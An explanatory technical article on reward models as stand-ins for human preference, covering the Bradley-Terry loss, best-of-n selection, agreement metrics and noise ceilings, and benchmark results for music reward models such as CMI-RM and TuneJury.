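# Reward models as stand-ins for human preference: agreement with listeners and readers, and best-of-n selection

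## Reward models and the choice among samples

A reward model is a learned function that scores an output of a generative system, usually using the prompt as well, to predict how much people would like the output. The output may be a summary, a picture, a spoken sentence or a piece of music. Developers can train a generator to produce outputs with higher scores, or they can leave the generator unchanged, draw n outputs for one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The second method is called best-of-n sampling. It is easy to set up, and its value depends on how well the scores match people's preferences.

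### Why a score replaces the listener

Reward models replace human listeners in best-of-n selection because listening to every sample takes so much time. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried best-of-n on music by generating ten 10-second clips for each of 2,183 prompts with each of two generators. One person would need about 121 hours to hear all 43,700 or so clips once, whereas a reward model can score them unattended.

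The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write the reward down. A person could not score everything the agent did, because such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So they showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent on it. A typical answer took three to five seconds, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip. They chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found them easier in some domains and they were just as useful for learning.

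*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to large language models that summarise Reddit posts. Summaries were usually scored with ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference text and tracked human opinion poorly. When a reward model trained on human comparisons replaced ROUGE, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate reference summaries, the figure was 43%. The paper names speech synthesis and music generation as future uses. Researchers have since built reward models for images, video and speech, as Ma and colleagues recount, and later for music. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) describes MusicRL as the first music generator fine-tuned on human feedback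 at scale, with roughly 300,000 pairwise preferences. That dataset remains private.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Comparisons produce wins and losses, while selection needs a number for each output. The usual bridge is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired contests, and which works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Give each output a positive strength u, and suppose that the chance of people preferring A to B is A's share of the combined strength:

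P(A preferred to B) = u_A / (u_A + u_B)

Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, u = e^r, so that the score r can take any value, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

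To train a reward model, developers collect N comparisons, each with a prompt x, a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l. Under the model, and treating the comparisons as independent, the probability of all the human choices together is the product of the individual probabilities. Making that product as large as possible is the same as making the average negative logarithm as small as possible:

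loss = −(1/N) × Σ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

For a single pair, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred output scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore adjusts the reward model most for pairs it ranks in the wrong order.

Only differences between scores enter this formula. Adding 100 to every score leaves the result unchanged, so pairwise data can identify only relative rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains such a term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels when two outputs for that prompt are compared. A clip that scores 1.4 for one prompt is thus not necessarily better than a clip that scores 0.9 for another. The zero point is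 a convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a mean of zero, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the reference summaries averaged zero.

The gap between two outputs' scores gives the odds that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. These odds depend on both how much better the output is and how much raters disagree, so the same improvement in a clip produces a smaller gap with a more divided group of raters.

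Unlike a chess player, a response in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with a public chatbot ranking based on more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. One comparison is too little to estimate a separate score for each response, so a neural network learns to compute scores from features that responses share. For text, developers commonly take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. For music, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, put a small network of about 2.8 million trainable parameters on top of existing, fixed encoders that turn the audio and the prompt into vectors.

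### Ratings instead of comparisons

Audio researchers often collect ratings rather than comparisons. Listeners rate each clip on a fixed scale, commonly 1 to 5, and the average for a clip is its mean opinion score (MOS). A reward model can learn to predict that average directly, by minimising the squared error. Ma and colleagues do both within one model. Pairs go through the Bradley-Terry loss, and for a clip with rating y and raw score s the loss is

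( 2 tanh(a·s + b) + 3 − y )²

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, so the predicted rating always lies between 1 and 5. The constants a and b start at 0.2 and 0, which gives a raw score of zero a rating of 3. After training, the constants are not used, and clips are ranked by raw score alone.

Ratings can show that every sample is bad, which comparisons cannot. If five clips all have a predicted MOS near 1.5, it makes sense to discard them all, but Bradley-Terry scores would not reveal this. However, a rating scale only works if raters use it the same way. Kim and colleagues argue that its use varies between people and between sessions, especially in music, where taste matters so much, and that this variation adds noise to the training data of a model trained on ratings. In a comparison, each rater only needs to apply their own standard consistently to two clips.

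Ratings can be converted into comparisons, but not the other way round. Kim and colleagues made training pairs from SongEval, a collection of songs rated by professional musicians, by keeping pairs whose average ratings differed by at least 0.5. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a small squared error on individual scores also limits the error in the predicted pairwise preferences. For choosing among samples, the decision between a squared-error loss on ratings and a Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons therefore depends largely on which data are less noisy. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that selection needs only the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward would pick the same winner. They propose replacing the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier trained to predict the winning response.

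### Whose judgement counts

The true quality of an output is how the intended human judges would rate it on average, which a reward model only estimates. Quality therefore depends on who those judges are. Stiennon and colleagues explicitly defined a good summary as one that they themselves judged good, and they trained hired labellers to match their judgement. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The researchers warned that this would be the wrong standard for tasks on which people differ about what is good, and that the people affected should then help to define it.

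Music looks like such a task. Kim and colleagues trained on pooled votes from visitors to a public comparison site, paid crowdworkers and professional musicians. A score fitted to those votes predicts the combined preference of all three groups rather than that of any actual listener.

Sun and colleagues spell out what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about the audience. Every output has one fixed underlying value, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the uncertainty in a comparison comes from drawing an annotator at random from the population. Two clips therefore receive equal scores whenever the population splits evenly between them, whether everybody is indifferent or half the listeners love the first clip and hate the second while the other half feel the reverse. The scores don't distinguish these cases, although the difference matters a great deal when choosing music for one particular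 person.

Researchers also differ on how to measure true quality. Some use an average rating, while others use a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one system's output to another's. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, favour the win rate because it is closer to how developers train and test reward models and because an average "true reward" may have no clear meaning in practice.

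### Many clips from one prompt

Best-of-n can choose among different clips only because generation is random. An autoregressive music system such as MusicGen builds a clip as a long sequence of audio codes, drawing each code from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the codes before it. A diffusion system such as AudioLDM 2 starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. With a different random seed, the same prompt gives a different clip, often of noticeably different quality. Prompts also leave much unspecified. Herremans and Roy give the example of "upbeat workout music", which could fairly produce retro guitar solos or techno pop.

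Listeners judge both musicality, which is how good a clip is as music, and prompt alignment, which is how well it matches the prompt. A slow cello piece may be lovely but useless to someone who asked for workout music. Ma and colleagues asked their annotators for a separate preference on each, and their reward model outputs two scores. Kim and colleagues' model outputs a single score, which follows musicality much more closely than alignment. This is probably partly because the raters for one source of its training data never saw the prompts, and another source contains no prompts.

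Ma and colleagues combine the two scores by taking their unweighted average before picking a clip. Adding a constant to either score doesn't change which clip is picked, but the spread of the scores matters. If musicality scores vary twice as much among the candidates as alignment scores do, musicality will determine most of the choices, even if no one intended to give it more weight.

### Best-of-n and top-k filtering on five clips

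Suppose a system produces five clips, in the order A to E, for the prompt "upbeat workout music". A reward model scores each clip together with the prompt. The last column gives the average rating from a large panel of the intended listeners, which nobody has in practice. All the numbers are invented.

| Clip | Reward score | Average listener rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| B | −0.8 | 2.2 |
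| C | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| D | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| E | 1.4 | 3.6 |

Best-of-n draws n clips, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 1 there is no selection, and the listener gets clip A. With n = 3 the candidates are A, B and C, and the listener gets C, which scores 1.1. With n = 5 the listener gets E, which scores 1.4. Adding 100 to every score would change none of these choices, so the lack of a fixed zero point in Bradley-Terry scores doesn't affect selection within a single prompt.

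As long as the earlier clips stay in the pool, the winning reward score can never fall as n grows, but the listeners' rating of the winning clip can. Here it rises from 3.0 to 3.9 and then drops to 3.6, which is still above the average of 3.16 for a clip drawn at random from the five. The reward model orders nine of the ten pairs as the listeners do, but the tenth, C against E, decides the outcome. This error is partly foreseeable from the scores, since a lead of 0.3 corresponds to a predicted preference of only 57%.

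Top-k filtering keeps the k highest-scored clips instead of one. With k = 2 it keeps E and C, including the listeners' favourite, which best-of-5 discards. This is useful when a person makes the final choice or when the remaining clips will be used as training data. The literature is not always consistent in its use of these terms. Ma and colleagues call their procedure top-k filtering, but they keep the single best clip out of 1, 3 or 10, which is best-of-n.

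### Selection and training

Selection leaves the generator as it was. According to *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), such methods require neither changes to the model's parameters nor access to them, so a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial system can still use best-of-n. Training on the reward changes the parameters. In the standard recipe the developer runs reinforcement learning to maximise

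average reward − β × KL divergence from the original generator

where the KL divergence measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved and β sets the price of moving it. The penalty is there because a generator under training may otherwise drift to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's data, where its scores mean little.

Training the larger model of Stiennon and colleagues (6.7 billion parameters) took about 320 GPU-days, but this is done only once, and each request afterwards needs a single sample. Best-of-n skips this training but generates n samples for every request, and it can only return a sample that the original generator produced. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof by Yang and colleagues that best-of-n asymptotically optimises the same penalised objective as that training.

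Rejection sampling, which has its own chapter in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), combines selection with training. The developer generates outputs, scores them and fine-tunes the generator on the best. Kim and colleagues did a version of this with music, generating 900 clips for 100 prompts and fine-tuning on the top 90. Selecting across prompts requires more of the scores than best-of-n does, because it compares score levels between prompts, which same-prompt comparisons leave undetermined. Direct preference optimisation trains the generator on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

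Best-of-n selection leaves the generator unchanged, but it is still vulnerable to errors in the reward score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* reports an example of this overoptimisation in an experiment on school mathematics problems, where the reward score kept rising with n while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

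## Measuring agreement with human judgement

Before using a reward model to select outputs, developers test it on human-judged outputs that were not in its training data. They usually report a single figure, such as a pairwise accuracy of 72% or a rank correlation of 0.66. This figure depends on how much the raters agree with each other and how different the compared outputs are, as well as on the quality of the reward model.

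### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of human-judged pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred output the higher score. Random guessing scores about 50%. Every error counts the same, whether the model misorders two nearly identical clips or ranks a badly distorted one above a good one.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of pairs. TuneJury, the music reward model of Kim and colleagues, picks the preferred clip in 90.8% of its test pairs from SongEval but only 67.4% of those from AIME. The SongEval pairs are easier because songs with similar ratings are not paired. The AIME pairs come from *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,500 people compared 6,000 songs generated by 12 systems. TuneJury's overall accuracy is 70.9%, but 77% of the test pairs are from AIME. If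 the test set were half AIME and half SongEval, its accuracy would be 79%.

### Linear and rank correlation

When people have rated each clip on a scale, researchers can compare the scores with the average ratings directly. The linear (Pearson) correlation is

r = covariance of scores and ratings / (SD of scores × SD of ratings)

where SD is the standard deviation. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. A few extreme clips can dominate it, and a score that orders every clip correctly still falls short of 1 if its relation to the ratings is curved.

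Rank correlations avoid both problems by using only the order. Spearman's coefficient replaces each score and rating by its rank and applies the same formula. Kendall's coefficient counts pairs of clips:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Without ties, Kendall's τ equals 2 × pairwise accuracy − 1. Kim and colleagues calculated that CMI-RM, the reward model of Ma and colleagues, correctly orders 74.3% of all possible pairs of 500 rated clips, which corresponds to a τ of 0.49. Ma and colleagues report a τ of 0.48 and a Spearman coefficient of 0.66 on the same clips. Because the two coefficients differ this much for the same model on the same clips, it makes no sense to compare one model's Spearman coefficient with another's τ.

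Rank correlations give no special weight to the top of the list, but best-of-n uses only the top-ranked item. Suppose a reward model orders ten clips perfectly except that it reverses the best three. Its Spearman coefficient is 0.95, but best-of-10 returns the third-best clip. If it reverses the worst three instead, the coefficient is the same, but best-of-10 returns the best clip.

### Calibration

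A Bradley-Terry model also predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scored clip, and calibration is how closely these predictions match people's choices. Among all pairs with a predicted preference of 70%, people should prefer the higher-scored clip about 70% of the time. To test this, researchers sort the pairs into bins by score margin and compare the average prediction in each bin with how often people preferred the higher-scored clip. The average gap across bins, weighted by the number of pairs in each, is the expected calibration error.

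Kim and colleagues did this for TuneJury with 2,035 test pairs in ten bins of roughly equal size. Five of the bins are shown here:

| Score margin | Predicted preference for the higher-scored clip | Observed preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 to 1.22 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 1.67 to 2.64 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 2.64 to 10.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The expected calibration error is small, at 0.034. The 0.46 in the first row is about one standard error below 0.5, so at margins under 0.13 the scores are essentially no help in predicting which clip people prefer.

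The 0.97 in the last row comes mostly from synthetic SongEval pairs, which are easier to judge because they differ widely in quality. Music Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two generated clips, supplied only 20 of the test pairs, and their largest margin, 2.44, was too small for that bin. In the next-lower bin, TuneJury is overconfident by 7 percentage points.

Good calibration on one set of clips may not carry over to others. Kim and colleagues also tested TuneJury on Music Arena votes from February and March 2026, many of which involved generators newer than its training data. For pairs with a margin above 1.2, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts at least 77% agreement, but voters agreed with TuneJury only 62% of the time.

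A reward model can do well on either accuracy or calibration and poorly on the other. A model that predicts 50% for every pair can be perfectly calibrated but is useless for selection. After Ma and colleagues first trained their reward model on preferences produced by a language model, it agreed with human musicality labels 71% of the time. However, its average loss on human labels could exceed 1.2, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50% for every pair, because it often made confident errors.

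*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) deliberately swapped the preferred and rejected responses in part of the training data. Accuracy hardly changed at first, while the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. This is to be expected, because if a fraction f of the labels is flipped at random, a true preference of p appears in the data as p(1 − 2f) + f. With f = 0.2, a preference of 80% becomes 68%, which is weaker but still favours the same response.

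Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so poor calibration alone doesn't harm it. Calibration matters when a developer uses the margin between scores, for instance to decide whether the top clip is enough of an improvement to justify generating more samples.

### The label-noise ceiling

No reward model can match every human label when people disagree. The label-noise ceiling is the highest accuracy any model could reach against such labels. Researchers can estimate it from how often two people agree.

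Ma and colleagues' CMI-Pref dataset contains 4,027 pairs of clips judged by 31 annotators. The researchers had the 500 test pairs annotated again, and the new musicality labels agreed with the original ones 75.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 71.1% to 78.7%). Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.504. Agreement was slightly lower, at 72.4%, among training pairs that happened to have several votes.

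Suppose first that every pair is equally noisy, and that a share q of raters prefers the more popular clip. Two random raters agree if both choose the popular clip or both choose the other one, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.752

which gives q = 0.855. The best possible model always picks the more popular clip, and it matches a random rater's label 85.5% of the time. The confidence interval for agreement translates into a range of 82.5% to 87.9% for this ceiling.

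A model can agree with human labels more often than humans agree with each other. CMI-RM matches the musicality labels in 78.2% of the test pairs, while a second round of human annotation matches them in 75.2%. This can happen because, when two people are compared, either of them may have an unusual opinion about a pair. When a model that has learned the majority view is compared with a person, only the person's labels contain unusual opinions.

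In reality, noise varies between pairs. Write d = 2q − 1 for the popular clip's lead, which runs from 0 (an even split) to 1 (unanimity). Averaging over pairs,

agreement = (1 + average of d²) / 2

ceiling = (1 + average of d) / 2

Agreement of 75.2% means that the average of d² is 0.504. Since d is at most 1, d² is never greater than d, so the average of d is at least 0.504 and the ceiling is at least 75.2%. The average of d is also at most the square root of 0.504, or 0.71, so the ceiling is at most 85.5%, the same figure as before. The ceiling would be 75.2% if raters were unanimous on about half of the pairs and evenly split on the rest.

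Noise probably does vary between pairs. Sun and colleagues cite psychological research to support this, and their simulated annotators mislabel a pair more often when the two responses have similar true rewards. CMI-Pref annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CMI-RM agreed with them in 82% of pairs when their confidence was above 3 and in 67% when it was below 3, although only 66 pairs were in the second group. If 95% of raters favoured the same clip in half of the pairs and 72% did in the other half, two raters would still agree about 75% of the time, but the ceiling would be just under 84%.

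The calculation assumes that each new label is one person's vote, drawn from the same population as the original votes. Ma and colleagues give the number of re-annotators as three in one place and four in another, and it is unclear how they combined the votes. If each new label were the majority of three votes, the equal-noise ceiling would fall to about 81%, because majority labels are less noisy, so more of the disagreement must come from the original labels. CMI-RM probably has at most a few percentage points left to gain on this test, but the exact number is uncertain.

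The size of the majority within each pair overstates the ceiling when there are few votes. If 70% of the population prefers a clip, the majority among three random voters averages 79%, and with a single voter it is always 100%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses a related bias in emotion labels, where researchers estimate the disagreement about each item from only a few annotations.

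### Ranking systems and ranking clips

Agreement also depends on what the reward model has to rank. Three tasks are easy to confuse:

- ranking systems by the average quality of their output
- ranking clips from different systems
- ranking clips that one generator made for one prompt

Best-of-n only ever does the last of these.

TuneJury's results on AIME show that a reward model can agree with listeners much more closely on the ranking of systems than on individual pairs of clips. Kim and colleagues averaged its scores for each of 13 systems (12 generators and a collection of real recordings) and compared the averages with how often each system won. The Spearman correlation was 0.98, and TuneJury ranked the top two and bottom two generators correctly. On the same test set, it picks the preferred clip in only 67% of pairs. Kim and colleagues treat the 0.98 as a consistency check, because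 TuneJury was trained on other AIME comparisons. When they left AIME out of the training data, pairwise accuracy fell to 62.5%.

Both results can be true because errors in individual scores mostly cancel out in an average. There are 1,560 test pairs, so each system appears about 240 times. If the error in one clip's score has a standard deviation of 0.8, the error in an average over 240 clips has a standard deviation of 0.05.

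The same gap between systems and individual outputs appears elsewhere. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) cites results for BLEU, which scores a translation by its word overlap with a reference translation. For translations into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgement was above 0.9 for systems but below 0.5 for individual segments. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of text metrics, reports the same pattern. Kim and colleagues tested TuneJury on nearly 8,000 recordings of generated singing, which it was not trained to judge. Its Spearman correlation with human judgement was 0.44 across 141 systems and 0.19 across individual recordings.

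Researchers have formal definitions for these levels. With m systems and n prompts, *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) defines them as

system-level correlation = C(average score of each system, average human rating of each system)

sample-level correlation = (1/n) × Σ C(scores for prompt i, human ratings for prompt i)

where C is any correlation coefficient and each prompt contributes m outputs, one from each system. According to *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), which tests metrics on generated stories, the per-prompt version shows how suitable a metric is as a reward, while the system-level version shows how suitable it is for comparing systems.

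The per-prompt version is closer to what best-of-n needs, but it still compares outputs from different systems. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists two further options, pooling all outputs or grouping them by system. Grouping by system removes differences between systems, but then compares outputs for different prompts. To reproduce the choice that best-of-n makes, a test has to compare outputs from the same system for the same prompt.

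Music preference datasets rarely compare two clips from the same system. In MusicPrefs, a dataset described in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025), every pair contains clips from two different systems. AIME probably has the same design, because its 15,600 comparisons work out to exactly 200 for each of the 78 possible pairings of 13 systems. The 67% accuracy on AIME therefore benefits from differences between generators.

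The choice of measure can also change which reward model looks best. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient, using 32 text metrics and six datasets. Pearson correlation over all outputs pooled was the best at telling metrics apart and at ranking them consistently. This supports using it to compare metrics, but does not show that it predicts how well a metric selects among outputs from one generator.

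### Restricted range

The main reason for caution is that clips from one generator usually differ less in quality than clips from many generators. Even if the reward model's errors stay the same size, they then matter more. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the correlation between score and quality is

r = √( variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error) )

As an invented example, suppose that the average quality of systems has a standard deviation of 1, that clips from the same system vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that score errors have a standard deviation of 0.8. If quality and error are normally distributed, pairwise accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between score and quality.

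| What the reward model ranks | Variance of quality | Variance of error | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System averages over 240 clips | 1.00 | 0.003 | above 0.99 | 98% |
| Clips from all systems, pooled | 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 80% |
| Clips from one system | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 68% |

The reward model is the same in every row. If clips for a single prompt vary even less, with a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.30 and the accuracy to 60%. The gain from best-of-n depends on both this accuracy and how much the candidates differ.

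Restricted range affects rankings of systems too, since ranking a strong system above a weak one is much easier than ranking two good ones. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, has close to zero correlation with human judgement for systems with very similar scores.

The example assumes that every clip gets its own independent error, but some errors are common to all clips from a generator. On the Music Arena votes from early 2026, TuneJury disagreed with 84% of the votes in favour of one older generator, MusicGen-medium, apparently because it scored that generator's clips too low. This kind of error reduces accuracy across systems but doesn't affect best-of-n, because shifting all of a generator's scores by the same amount doesn't change which of its clips scores highest. Kim and colleagues propose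 adjusting each generator's scores by a constant fitted to about 100 new votes. This correction improves agreement across systems by about 5 percentage points but, for the same reason, cannot improve best-of-n.

A reward model may also partly learn to recognise good generators instead of good clips. Kim and colleagues found that clips from Music Arena pairs with lyrics score 0.44 higher on average than clips from instrumental pairs. They suspect the gap reflects the popular generators that dominate the pairs with lyrics, not the quality of the singing. Recognising the generator raises accuracy on pairs from different systems but doesn't help when all the candidates come from the same one. Accuracy across systems could understate or overstate accuracy within one system, but overstating it is more likely because clips from one system span a narrower range of quality.

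### Ties and "both bad" votes

People often cannot choose between two clips, and most evaluations drop these cases. Ma and colleagues kept 1,340 of 2,800 Music Arena records after removing failed generations, ties and votes that both clips were bad. They argue that users vary in how large a difference they need before expressing a preference. *APEX* (2026), which predicts the popularity of AI-generated songs, uses the same filter on later Music Arena data and keeps 1,259 battles.

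The dropped votes can be a large share of the total. Kim and colleagues report that in April 2026, 25% of Music Arena votes were "both bad" and another 10% were ties. TuneJury agreed with 64% of the remaining votes that they could test. If it got half credit for each vote without a winner, as a coin flip would, its agreement rate would be about 59%.

Dropping ties is fairly harmless for selection, since a listener who likes two clips equally loses nothing whichever one the reward model picks. Dropping "both bad" votes is a greater loss, because they identify pairs where neither choice would have satisfied the listener, which pairwise accuracy cannot measure.

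CMI-Pref does not allow ties, so annotators must choose even when they can barely hear a difference. Its labels therefore include close calls that Music Arena users could have marked as ties, which should lower the dataset's noise ceiling. This makes accuracy on the two datasets hard to compare, as do their different raters and clips. Recording the strength of each preference keeps more information. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on graded preferences were better calibrated and less confident about subtle differences. Kim and colleagues take a simpler approach and train on ties with a target probability of 0.5, but still exclude them when calculating accuracy.

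### The choice of raters

Agreement with human judgement depends on who is asked and what they are asked. *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (2026) uses five public music datasets, two with expert ratings and three with pairwise votes. To make them comparable, it keeps one judgement from each, such as "musical impression" in MusicEval and the overall vote in Music Arena. These judgements differ slightly, since a Music Arena user may well vote for a clip because it fits the prompt better.

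The MusicPrefs researchers hid the prompt from their Amazon Mechanical Turk raters so that how well a clip matched it would not influence them, and asked separately about fidelity (sound quality) and musicality. The two answers favoured the same clip in only 61% of pairs, compared with about half if they were unrelated. A reward model that predicted fidelity preferences perfectly would therefore be right about musicality in 61% of pairs. In CMI-Pref, where annotators read the prompt first and judged musicality and prompt alignment, the two preferences matched in 82% of votes.

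How much of a clip annotators hear can also affect their labels. The median clip in CMI-Pref lasts 30 seconds, but annotators listened to a clip for a median of 13.5 seconds and often decided before hearing all of it. Ma and colleagues see this as efficient, but a flaw near the end of a clip may have had no effect on the label.

A small experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests how much the choice of raters can change the apparent ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. Two of the researchers independently judged the same 30 Music Arena pairs without seeing the votes. They agreed with the public vote on 19 and 21 pairs (63% and 70%), and with each other on 26 (87%). The researchers acknowledge that these percentages are very uncertain with so few pairs. If the difference is real, a reward model trained to match these two people could reach a much higher accuracy than one trained on public votes,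 while being a worse guide to what visitors to the site prefer.

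## How closely music reward models agree with listeners

Music reward models pick the clip listeners prefer in roughly 70 to 75% of pairs when the generators are about as old as the reward model's training data. On votes involving newer generators, agreement has dropped as low as 54%. The best-documented models are CMI-RM, from Ma and colleagues, and TuneJury, from Kim and colleagues.

### How CMI-RM and TuneJury work

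For both models, the developers trained only a small scoring network on top of frozen audio and text encoders.

CMI-RM takes a music clip and its prompt, which can include a text description, lyrics and a reference recording to imitate or continue. The MuQ-MuLan encoder processes all of these inputs, and a vector of zeros replaces any that are missing. A four-layer transformer combines the parts of the prompt, another layer relates the prompt to the clip, and a small final network outputs one score for musicality and one for alignment. The trainable part has about 30 million parameters.

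Ma and colleagues trained CMI-RM in two stages. First, they had Qwen3-Omni, a language model that accepts audio, compare 129,545 pairs of clips in both orders. The order affected its answers: the same set of clips won 52% of the musicality comparisons when they came first and 59% when they came second. The researchers kept the pairs for which Qwen3-Omni gave the same answers in both orders, about 110,000 in all. To prevent overconfidence, they trained CMI-RM to predict these preferences with a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. They then fine-tuned it on 6,647 human-labelled examples from CMI-Pref and MusicEval, a set of generated clips with expert ratings.

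After the first stage alone, CMI-RM matched 70.8% of the human musicality labels in the CMI-Pref test set, compared with 60.4% for Qwen3-Omni. Discarding the pairs that Qwen3-Omni labeled inconsistently probably removed many of its errors. The machine labels helped less once human labels were available. Fine-tuning on CMI-Pref gave 77.8% accuracy with the machine labels and 75.0% without them, a difference of 14 pairs out of 500.

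TuneJury takes only a prompt and a clip and outputs a single score. The encoder LAION-CLAP turns the clip and the prompt into 512 numbers each, and MERT, a music encoder, adds 1,024 for the clip. A network with four hidden layers and 2.8 million parameters turns these 2,048 numbers into the score. Kim and colleagues trained it only on human-rated pairs. Of these 17,554 pairs, 12,480 come from AIME, 2,491 from SongEval, 2,012 from MusicPrefs and 571 from Music Arena.

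TuneJury mostly scores the audio, and the prompt has little effect on its accuracy. Removing the prompt changed the preferred clip in 169 of 2,035 test pairs. TuneJury was right on 89 of those pairs with the prompt and 80 without it.

### Other ways to score music

SongEval-RM, Audiobox-Aesthetics and MuQ-Eval predict average ratings from the audio alone. SongEval-RM predicts five ratings: musicality, coherence, memorability, clarity of structure and naturalness of the vocal phrasing. According to *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), it was trained on 16 experts' ratings of 2,399 full-length songs in English and Chinese, most of them AI-generated. Audiobox-Aesthetics also covers speech and other sounds, and gives separate scores for production quality, production complexity, enjoyment and usefulness. For *MuQ-Eval*, Zhu, Chen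 and Li (2026) trained a small network on top of a frozen music encoder, using expert ratings from MusicEval.

The PAM score comes from prompting an existing audio-language model about a clip's quality, so it needs no human ratings for training. Developers can also prompt a general model such as Gemini or Qwen3-Omni to rate a clip or choose between two.

### CMI-RewardBench

Ma and colleagues built CMI-RewardBench from four sets of human judgements:

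- **PAM:** 500 clips with average ratings for musicality and alignment, from four generators and a collection of real recordings. It was published with the PAM score and shares its name.
- **MusicEval:** 413 generated clips with expert ratings of their musical impression.
- **Music Arena:** 1,340 votes between two clips, from July to December 2025.
- **CMI-Pref:** 500 pairs with separate preferences for musicality and alignment, split equally between prompts with text only, text and lyrics, text and a reference recording, and all three.

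The table gives the musicality results. An asterisk marks an in-distribution result, meaning that the developers trained the model on other examples from the same dataset. The figures for TuneJury, Audiobox-Aesthetics, MuQ-Eval and the PAM score are from Kim and colleagues, and the rest are from Ma and colleagues.

| Scorer | PAM (Spearman) | MusicEval (Spearman) | Music Arena (accuracy) | CMI-Pref (accuracy) |
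|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMI-RM | 0.66 | 0.83* | 73.4% | 78.2%* |
| SongEval-RM | 0.70 | 0.69 | 73.9% | 72.4% |
| TuneJury | 0.61 | 0.67 | 71.9%* | 71.4% |
| Audiobox-Aesthetics | 0.54 | 0.62 | 67.4% | 71.6% |
| MuQ-Eval | 0.50 | 0.81* | 67.6% | 66.0% |
| PAM score | 0.61 | 0.67 | 67.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.49 | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.60 | 0.60 | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.41 | 0.31 | 59.6% | 60.4% |

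Reward models can do much better on in-distribution data than on other data. MuQ-Eval has a correlation of 0.81 on MusicEval, which is in-distribution, but only 0.50 on PAM. Kim and colleagues don't count TuneJury's Music Arena result as in-distribution because they removed all the test votes from its training data, but they trained it on 571 other votes from the same site and roughly the same months. When they left those votes out of training, its accuracy was 69.1%.

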